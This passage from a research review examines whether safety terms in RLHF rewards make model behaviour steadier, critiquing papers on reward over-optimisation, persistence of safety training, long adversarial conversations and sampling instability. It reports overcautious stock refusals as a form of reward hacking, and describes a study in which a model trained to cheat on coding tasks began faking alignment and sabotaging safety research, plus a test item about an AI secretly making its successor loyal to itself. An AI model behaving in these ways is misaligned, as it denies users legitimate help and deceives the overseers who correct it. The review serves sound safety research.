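Collecting new comparisons during training may help more. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting a run into k rounds, each with a new proxy trained on the latest policy's responses, adds b × d × log k to the final gold reward. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 4, one long round gives a reward of about 1.2, while four short ones give 4. They didn't test this, and the calculation assumes each new proxy is as good as the first. It still supports Safe RLHF's use of fresh labels in each round.

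### What over-optimised safety looks like

Gao and colleagues used no safety data, but their argument applies to any learned score. A reward model that only approximates harmlessness may score answers higher when they contain an apology, a warning or a helpline number, because these were common in the safe answers it was trained on. The policy can then raise its score by adding them to every answer, even when the question is harmless.

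Anthropic saw something similar in 2022. *Constitutional AI* reports that over-trained models became too harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance to most of their answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". It seemed to help to rewrite the principles to discourage accusatory responses, and to train the reward model on the labelling model's probabilities instead of rounding them to 0 or 1. Rounded labels push scores to extremes, as DROPJ's labels for unsafe clips do. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lists a stock refusal about self-harm as an example of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward), with the comment "Overly cautious responses".

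These examples show that the problem exists but not when it begins or how fast it grows. Finding that out requires measuring safety separately from the reward throughout a training run. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly does this, using harmless and risky questions about images. It separates the training reward from whether the response is right, so needless refusals count as failures even if they score well. The paper identifies over-refusal, invented visual evidence and collapse into a fixed template as the main ways to exploit the reward.

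*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly separates the reward that models can observe from a hidden measure of safety, using simple simulated environments called gridworlds. Reinforcement learning reliably raised the observed reward but didn't improve safety, and sometimes made it worse. The paper attributes this to a lack of exploration, since the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy quickly and settled on it before discovering the safe one. This is good evidence that a rising reward can hide a safety problem. But a gridworld's reward is written into its program, so the result doesn't show how a learned harmlessness score would behave.

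Rewarding harmless-looking reasoning could teach a model to disguise misbehaviour rather than avoid it, so OpenAI hides the chain of thought from its automated graders during reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* instead rewards safe reasoning directly, so its reasoning scores need an independent check.

### Putting a ceiling on the reward

One way to delay over-optimisation is to make very high scores worth less. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose Preference As Reward (PAR), which leaves the reward model alone but transforms its score before the policy receives it:

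reward = sigmoid(score of the response − score of a reference response)

The reward is the sigmoid of the response's score minus the reference's score, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference. A tie gives a reward of 0.5 and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88, but leads of 6 and 10 points both give more than 0.99. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, which are often the least reliable. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 also makes them easier for PPO's critic to predict.

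The team trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples of general preference data, and compared PAR with seven other remedies. DeepSeek-V3 then judged each trained model's AlpacaEval 2.0 answers against those of the model before reinforcement learning, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for answer length.

| Training | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
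| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped reward | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Averaged reward models (WARM) | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Reward rescaled by its range (Minmax) | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

(The team chose the best checkpoint on a different test, which is why PAR's final result can beat its "best" one.)

At its best, ordinary PPO produced as good a model as PAR did, but further training ruined it. PAR's advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to stop training at the right moment. When training continued for a second pass, PAR held up while WARM and Minmax deteriorated. Fu and colleagues claim in their abstract that PAR leads competing methods by at least 5 percentage points, but its lead over Minmax here is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment. They also accept that any policy will exploit its reward model if training goes on long enough.

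The PAR paper proves that the sigmoid gives the least noisy policy updates, but only among rewards with the same average value for each response. This in effect compares PAR with noisier versions of itself, so the case for PAR over the raw score depends on the experiments. In those experiments, GRPO didn't over-optimise even without PAR, and adding PAR improved it only slightly. The team suspects this is because GRPO has no critic to destabilise. PAR may therefore help less with safety methods that use GRPO, such as NSPO and *SAVeR²*.

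These experiments did not test harmlessness, because the repeat on HH-RLHF used only helpfulness comparisons. The sigmoid might cause trouble with a safety score because it flattens low scores as well as high ones. A response 4 points below the reference earns about 0.02 and one 10 points below earns almost 0, so a mildly harmful answer and a disastrous one would receive nearly the same reward. Engineers who want to use PAR for safety might need a separate limit on severe harm.

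### When a policy becomes too predictable

Reinforcement learning can also fail when a policy stops producing varied responses. This sharp loss of variety, called entropy collapse, is hard to reverse because the policy rarely produces the alternatives it would need to learn from. A policy may well collapse to a stock refusal, since the same sentence fits thousands of harmful prompts.

*SAFE* (Maity, 2026) describes a late collapse in a run with an early version of the method. Over 150 steps, the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41 while the estimated KL divergence rose from −0.09 to 2.89. (True KL divergence can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can.) Maity attributes the failure to entropy collapse, though the figures for that run don't include entropy.

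SAFE tries to prevent such failures by changing PPO in three ways:

- **Pessimistic value estimates.** Two critics predict the reward, and SAFE combines their predictions into one closer to the lower. Depending on the settings, predictions of 1 and 2 might become 1.28 instead of the average, 1.5.
- **Entropy-dependent KL control.** There is no KL penalty until the estimated divergence passes a threshold. Beyond it, the penalty grows with the square of the excess and is larger when entropy is low. With Maity's settings, the penalty at an entropy of 1 is about 3.6 times the penalty at 4.
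- **An adaptive threshold.** A controller allows more divergence when the reward is improving quickly and less when progress stalls.

Maity trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with LoRA on 5,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, using an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. The table compares SAFE with PPO over a reported 2,000 steps.

| Measure | PPO | SAFE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward over the run | 0.689 | 0.725 |
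| Average reward over the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| Reward drops of more than 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the critic's loss | 28 | 435 |

SAFE's reward was steadier, but both methods ended with almost the same reward, so most of the difference in average reward comes from earlier in training. SAFE was meant to stabilise the critic, but the critic's loss spiked about 15 times as often as it did with the other method. Maity reports overwhelming statistical significance, but the tests treat every training step as a separate observation. Neighbouring steps in a run are closely related, so the tests can't show that a second run would give the same result.

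The paper's figures also conflict. One table gives SAFE's average KL divergence as 0.173 and another as −0.053. The total training time of 1,952 seconds, at 3.9 seconds per step, implies about 500 steps, not 2,000.

Parts of SAFE's design are also questionable. The controller relaxes its limit when the score rises, but the score also rises during over-optimisation, so SAFE could loosen the limit just when the policy is exploiting a flaw in the reward model. Maity expects pessimistic value estimates to make the policy less responsive to sudden high rewards. In SAFE's formula, however, a response's advantage is its reward minus the critics' estimate, so a lower estimate makes the advantage larger. The method then standardises advantages within each batch, which cancels any bias that all the responses share.

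Maity acknowledges that the experiment didn't test the components separately or check for reward hacking. It also didn't measure how often the model gave harmful answers. The results are therefore evidence that the reward score was steadier in one setting, but not that the model was more consistently safe.

### Do conflicting values make training unstable?

Reddy and Liu (2026) argue in *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution*, listed for ICML 2026, that compressing conflicting values into a single reward number makes training unstable. In one of their prompts, a seller wants a slow phone charger to sound fast, which sets helpfulness against honesty.

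They measure instability by the curvature of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If the weights are at a minimum and move a small distance s in the direction where the loss bends most sharply, then:

increase in loss ≈ ½ × λ × s²

Here λ is the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and is unrelated to the multiplier in Safe RLHF. The larger λ is, the more damage small changes to the weights can do. When s is 0.01, the loss rises by about 0.20 if λ is 4,084 and by about 0.07 if λ is 1,403.

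The researchers trained four versions of a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model with GRPO. Three first learned to imitate stronger models' answers, either alone or with a chain of thought. In the "annealing" version, the chain of thought first explores both values, then weighs them and ends with a decision. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice safety test.

| Training before GRPO | Top eigenvalue | SafetyBench |
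| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4,084 | 43.7% |
| Answers only | 1,403 | 48.7% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 1,346 | 53.7% |
| Annealing chain of thought | 1,218 | 64.0% |

Reddy and Liu conclude that scalar rewards are badly suited to value conflicts. But all four versions used the same scalar reward, so the reward can't explain the differences between them. The big drop in λ came from imitating good answers first. To test their conclusion, they would need to vary the reward, for example by comparing a reward trained on conflicting values with one trained on a single value.

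Curvature was also a poor guide to safety. The largest drop in λ, from 4,084 to 1,403, came with a 5-point gain on SafetyBench, within the margin of error. The much smaller drop between the two kinds of reasoning came with a gain of about 10 points. A one-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same order of eigenvalues, so the effect of imitation on curvature may well be general. Still, λ describes the surface around the finished model, not how the model's behaviour changed from step to step. Reddy and Liu call it a heuristic that doesn't guarantee stability.

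### Is it the safety content that matters?

No experiment here shows that the safety content of a reward makes training steadier. PAR steadied training by limiting and centring the reward score, using helpfulness data. SAFE changed the critic and the KL control but used the same reward model as its PPO baseline.

A separate harm scorer could plausibly help the reward hold up, because it makes different mistakes from a helpfulness scorer, so a response that exploits one might still lose points on the other. But it could also make training less stable. Llama 2's switching rule makes the reward jump at a threshold, and Safe RLHF keeps changing the weight on harm, so the policy's objective shifts during training.

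The quality of the safety labels may matter far more than the amount of safety data. HH-RLHF has less than half as many comparisons for harmlessness as for helpfulness, but under Aouad and colleagues' rule that difference lowers the achievable gain by only about 4%. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold scorer is right by definition, so their curves leave out any gap between the labels and what people want. That gap could be wide for harmlessness, because many of the "less harmful" responses in HH-RLHF were nonsense or still harmful.

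A fair test would train copies of the same model on two rewards, one for helpfulness alone and one that also includes safety, with the same range, average and spread, and the same KL penalty in training. Matching the range is essential because bounds alone might make a reward steadier than an unbounded helpfulness score. OpenAI's safe-completions reward, for example, always lies between 0 and 1. The researchers would also need several runs with each reward, and independent judges to check for harmful answers and needless refusals at regular intervals, because the reward score alone can't reveal over-optimisation.

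## Does safety in the reward make behaviour steadier over the long run?

Safe behaviour has to last beyond the training run that produced it. Researchers have measured instability when developers train released models further, when users hold long conversations with them or set them long tasks, and when someone asks the same question twice. But hardly anyone has compared models trained with and without a safety reward, which is necessary to find out whether the reward helps.

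### Later training with a maths reward

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning on maths or code affects a model's safety. The verifiable reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward did not depend on safety, so the experiment tests whether a model's existing safety survives training that doesn't reward it.

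Their theory starts from the exact solution for the best policy under a KL penalty. It treats each response as following one of several paths, and each path has its own chance of being correct and of being safe. Training multiplies the probability of each path by a weight, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

weight = e^(chance of being correct / β)

change in safety = covariance(safety, weight) / average weight

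The covariance and the average are taken over the paths of the model before training. The proof by Cho and colleagues gives the exact change in safety, including its direction, although they present the second formula as an upper limit on how far safety can drift. Training makes the model safer if correct paths also tend to be safe, and less safe if they tend to be unsafe. If correctness and safety are unrelated, training leaves safety unchanged.

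Suppose half of a model's paths lead to the right answer. With β at 1, training raises their share to about 73%. If correct paths are safe 90% of the time and wrong ones 70%, the share of safe paths rises from 80% to about 85%. If the two rates are swapped, it falls to about 75%.

Cho and colleagues argue that a well-designed reward makes correctness and safety independent because it gives no reward outside its own task. Every response to a request about weapons then earns the same reward, so the formula predicts no change. But the formula treats each prompt separately, as if maths training couldn't affect answers about weapons. It ignores the weights that all prompts share, as does Chen and colleagues' theorem about mixing safety examples into fine-tuning. Maths training is most likely to damage safety through these shared weights.

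The paper also gives a worst-case limit on the change in safety for prompts where independence fails, but this limit can be too loose to help. In the example above, with β at 0.001 (the value used for the largest model), the best policy puts almost all its probability on correct paths. The limit is then 1, which covers the full range of safety from 0 to 1.

The experiments used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and five sets of harmful prompts. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 3 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by about 25 points after training to imitate worked reasoning. The table shows results for the largest set, which has 1,000 prompts, alongside MATH500 scores.

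| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 62.6% → 52.6% | 63.6% → 80.2% |
| 7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.1% → 28.2% | 64.6% → 78.2% |
| 7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.3% → 17.1% | 77.2% → 76.2% |
| 7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% → 14.9% | not reported |
| 32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.9% → 15.7% | 81.6% → 82.2% |
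| 32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% → 27.5% | 81.6% → 93.2% |
| 32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% → 50.3% | 81.6% → 91.6% |

Only the maths model improved on these prompts, and it had answered most of them harmfully at the start. Harmful answers rose slightly in all three reinforcement learning runs that started from chat models. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 58 more harmful answers per 1,000, a rise too large to attribute to chance in the test, although it barely changed on the other four sets.

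The comparison with imitation is also uneven. At 32 billion parameters, imitation greatly improved the model's maths, while reinforcement learning raised its MATH500 score by only 0.6 points. Training that hardly changes a model will probably do little harm to its safety. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same gain in capability.

### Why safety might spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason to expect later training to undo safety. They call it elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to what it learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. When a little new data arrives, the model's fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

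dataset size × change in fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If the pretraining text is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, a disturbance changes the model's fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weakest spring furthest. Their theory assumes the model learned all the datasets together, but in practice safety data usually come near the end of training.

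In the main experiment, the team trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers were safer at first, but they lost their safety faster and ended up less safe after the unsafe training. This "rebound" was stronger in the larger Qwen models, which ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

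A second experiment is less convincing. Ji and colleagues saved each model at three stages of fine-tuning and found that training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. They take this to mean that a model returns to an earlier state more easily than it moves forward to a later one. The pattern held in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal (0.1719 and 0.1721). The two losses also come from different texts, and some texts are easier to predict than others.

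The rebound result gives reason to doubt that more safety training makes safety last longer. However, the experiments used imitation without a reward, and data chosen to make the models unsafe. Ordinary later training might erode safety less. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links the reversion mainly to examples that produce large gradients, where the new answers differ most from what the safe model would have said. Developers might therefore preserve safety by choosing later training examples carefully.

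### Putting safety in the pretraining data

If models drift back towards their pretraining, one response is to build safety into the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary text. For another, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents, such as news stories and research papers, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved well.

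To test the models, the team wrote 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, an AI designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Across the questions, the model trained on ordinary text picked the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on good examples picked it 9% of the time. The good examples were synthetic documents describing the same scenarios as the questions, so the model might have memorised the right choices. But on separate questions with no matching documents, the rates were similar, at 40% and 6%.

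Tice and colleagues then gave every version the same post-training. They trained each one to imitate about 2 million conversations, then applied DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. Both stages included safety examples. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the version pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. The advantage therefore persisted through substantial later training. Pretraining on good examples lowered average capability on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

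Another version, pretrained on extra stories of *misaligned* AI, also behaved better after post-training than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, so the effect isn't simply copying what the text describes. They couldn't afford repeat runs, which take roughly 20,000 GPU hours each, and they left out reinforcement learning. Picking the better of two actions in a questionnaire is also far easier than behaving well through a long task.

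Adding the documents only in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of pretraining, captured most of the benefit with much less compute. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) tested this approach further. It improved an existing training pipeline in favourable conditions, but small amounts of conflicting data later on could override what the model had learned. The main experiments used one simple setting and few training seeds, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes teaching safety and general reasoning together at this stage, with both kinds of example in the same format, which might make the safety training harder to override.

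### Safety preferences, then helpfulness preferences

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this question. The experiment used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model works with simulated software tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. For example, a user who asks an agent to free as much disk space as possible doesn't want it to delete important files. Other language models give each attempt separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

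Plaut expected the models to start out safe and then lose their safety. Instead, all 19 of the open-weight models he tested before any new training scored poorly, because they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. Their developers' safety training had apparently not carried over to this kind of task. He therefore used DPO to train four models for safety first, then trained them for helpfulness and measured how much of the safety remained:

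persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

If a model scores 1.0 after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone and 2.26 after both, persistence is (2.26 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0), or 84%. Plaut reports an average of 84% over the four models. The test tasks were new to the models, and the scores came from a different evaluator than the one used in training, so the models hadn't just learned to satisfy one evaluator.

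Here the safety preferences were the variable, and their effect lasted. But the second round of training also changed helpfulness only slightly. The models trained on safety first stayed markedly less helpful than those trained on helpfulness alone, so part of the persistence may be that a second round of DPO changed the models little. DPO also penalises distance from a reference model, which in the second round was the safe model. Using that reference is realistic for a developer who fine-tunes a safe model, but it favours safety.

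Across all the training orders, helpfulness fell as safety rose (R² = 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight line). Training on both together gave a result on the same line. The training data included agents that did well on both, for instance by gathering information and then offering the user clear options. But none of the training runs taught the models to do this consistently, so the models that stayed safer also stayed less helpful.

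Changes between commercial releases are much harder to interpret. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models from four families and found that attack success rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, while it fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude models still gave the least harmful responses overall. Like the refusal rates in Anthropic's system cards, these figures can't be traced to a change in the reward.

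### Long conversations

A model can also change its behaviour within one conversation, with its weights fixed. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026), a second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. The study used two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A classifier judged every answer, and the table shows the share it judged safe.

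| Model | Request | 1st answer | 6th answer | 51st answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A perfect score on the first answer was a poor predictor of safety on the fiftieth, and most of the decline came early. If the Llama model never went back to refusing after its first unsafe medical answer, the risk of a first failure would be about 16% per answer up to the sixth and about 1.5% per answer after that. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a method for training image-and-text models on multi-turn conversations, uses this risk, called the hazard rate, to examine whether training can delay failure or prevent it altogether.

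The simulated user's messages became safer over time while the assistant's answers became less safe. Salmani and Lewis therefore think the conversation's history matters, since earlier concessions remain in the context and may make further ones more likely. They also acknowledge that a classifier can label a message harmless, such as a request for more detail, when it still serves the harmful goal. The study shows that long conversations can defeat safety training, but it covered only two requests and three models, and no human checked the labels, so the exact rates shouldn't be generalised. It tested existing models, so it can't show whether a different reward would have helped.

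*Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a bounded random process instead of a steady decline. For example, if each turn removes a fifth of the existing drift and the user's pressure adds 0.1, drift levels off at 0.5. The level where it settles can still be unsafe. The paper also distinguishes losing information from earlier in the conversation (context drift) from departing from intended values (alignment drift). A safety reward would presumably do more to reduce alignment drift than context drift.

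A model's values can shift even when the user isn't hostile. In *Model vs. User* (2026), models expressed their values most strongly in the first reply, then moved towards the user's milder position. The paper also tested four ways of steering a model's values without further training. In one condition, all four moved a Llama model towards valuing power over universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in the first few turns, but under one of them the model had returned to universalism by turn 7.

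### Long tasks

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, uses the term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. An agent that works for hours with nobody watching has many chances to drift. It may also behave quite differently from a chatbot built on the same model.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found such a split in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in some of the coding environments Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in ways nobody had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned and trying to sabotage safety research.

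The team then applied ordinary RLHF for safety, using prompts that resembled chats. The model then looked aligned in chat-like tests but remained misaligned in agentic tasks. It worked better to use more varied prompts in the safety training, to prevent the cheating in the first place, or to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. Telling the model this apparently stopped it from learning that it was the kind of model that breaks rules. The results suggest that the range of situations a safety reward covers matters at least as much as whether there is one.

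### The same question twenty times

Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings that control how random the word choice is). A language model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. A prompt's stability is the share of its 20 responses with the most common label.

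| Model | Prompts whose label changed | Average stability | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.7% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

Gemma was the steadiest of the four models and refused least. It complied fully about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% for Qwen3, one of the two least steady. A model can be steady without being safe, because one that explains how to build a bomb 20 times out of 20 has a perfect stability of 1, while one that refuses 19 times out of 20 has 0.95. Rewarding stability alone could therefore produce a consistently harmful model.

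Randomness still matters, because a user can keep trying. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, a user who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of getting at least one response that isn't a refusal. Larsen also found that a single test of the Llama model matched its most common response only 92.5% of the time, so a safety test that uses each question only once can be misleading.

Some of the measured instability comes from the test. Even at a temperature of zero, when a model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model, got more than one label across the five seeds. Small differences in computation and inconsistent judging both contributed. The share of prompts on which the Llama model's label changed was 32% under one judge and 27% under another. Higher temperatures made behaviour less steady but not more harmful. Full compliance was lowest,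 at 3%, at the highest temperature, possibly because the answers were less coherent. Cho and colleagues also saw no rise in harm at higher temperatures in their 32-billion-parameter model.

The four models differ in almost everything, including their safety training, so the table can't show what made Gemma steady. A better clue is that stability averaged 0.57 for requests for copyrighted text but 0.99 for those about self-harm. Larsen thinks this is because safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm. If so, a reward with clear rules might make refusals more consistent. But there were only 15 self-harm prompts, and they may also be easier to recognise.

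Inconsistency may become a bigger issue as models take on harder work. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a paper by Anthropic researchers which claims that frontier systems will fail unpredictably rather than through coherent misalignment, and argues that the claim needs closer scrutiny before it shapes policy. Statisticians separate the two kinds of failure by splitting the average squared error:

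average squared error = (average error)² + variance

Suppose the correct order is 100 parts. One agent always orders 150, and another orders 50 or 150 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 2,500, but the first agent's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Reducing variance would help only the second agent, because the first is already perfectly steady.

### Reasons for expecting steadiness, and for doubting it

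The best theoretical argument for a safety reward comes from Cho and colleagues' work on rewards that don't include safety. Their proof doesn't require the reward to be verifiable, so the formula also applies to a reward that includes safety. Safe paths then get larger weights. As long as safety doesn't conflict too strongly with the rest of the reward, the covariance is positive and training pushes the model towards safety.

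This works only while the safety reward is present and accurate. If another developer later trains the model purely on maths, the earlier reward no longer influences training, and only its effect on the weights remains. The argument therefore supports keeping safety in the reward at every stage. It gives no reason to expect the effects of one stage of safety training to last through the next. The evidence for that is Plaut's 84% figure, with all its qualifications.

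The essay *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* argues that an initially aligned system will tend to drift into misalignment after enough modifications if developers select for apparent alignment using fixed, unreliable measures. This is a reason to doubt that behaviour will stay steady over the long run, even if the safety measure is never removed. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault and a fixed test catches 90% of these faults. Then 0.2% of updates introduce a fault that the test misses. After 500 updates, the chance that the test has missed at least one fault is about 63%.

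Real training might do better, because later updates could also remove faults and developers can replace their tests. Safe RLHF, for example, collected new attacks and labels in every round. But real training might also do worse, because a frozen reward model is a fixed measure too. Reinforcement learning favours outputs that the model wrongly scores highly, so the faults that get through won't be a random 10%. The essay's argument is plausible and suggests that a safety reward needs regular updates to keep behaviour steady for long, but nobody has measured how quickly such faults build up in real systems.

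### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test would start with one base model and make four versions of it:

| Version | Text added at the end of pretraining | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety | Neutral | Helpfulness only |
| Safety in the score | Neutral | Helpfulness and safety in one reward |
| Safety as a limit | Neutral | Helpfulness, with a limit on harm |
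| Safety in pretraining | AI systems behaving well | Helpfulness only |

Adding the text at the end of pretraining would avoid four full pretraining runs. Tice and colleagues got much of their effect with one billion extra tokens, half of them synthetic. The neutral text should be the same length, and all four versions should use the same prompts and the same helpfulness scorer. Each version would need several training seeds.

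The researchers would then pick checkpoints with the same KL divergence from the original base model and similar maths and code scores, so that no version looks steadier only because training changed it less. Some versions may never match on both measures, so the researchers should also publish the results for every checkpoint.

All four versions would go through three kinds of test:

- **Later training.** Each gets maths with a verifiable reward, then separately more helpfulness training, and separately a few hundred unsafe examples like those in Ji and colleagues' experiment.
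- **Long interactions.** Each holds conversations of 50 replies with an ordinary user and with a persistent attacker, and carries out long tasks with written limits on what it may do. The researchers record when the first failure occurs.
- **Repeated samples.** Each answers the same harmful and harmless requests 20 times at several temperatures. The researchers report how often it is wrong as well as how often it changes its mind.

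The harmless requests would expose a model that is consistent only because it refuses everything. Independent judges should score all the results.

Even with clean data, the safer version may not be the steadier one. Suppose the version with safety in the reward gives safe answers to 98% of harmful requests and drops to 88% after maths training, while the version without it goes from 70% to 69%. The first version is safer throughout but loses ten times as much. Showing that the reward itself makes behaviour steadier would require the first version to lose less than one that started out equally safe, such as the version with safety in its pretraining data.
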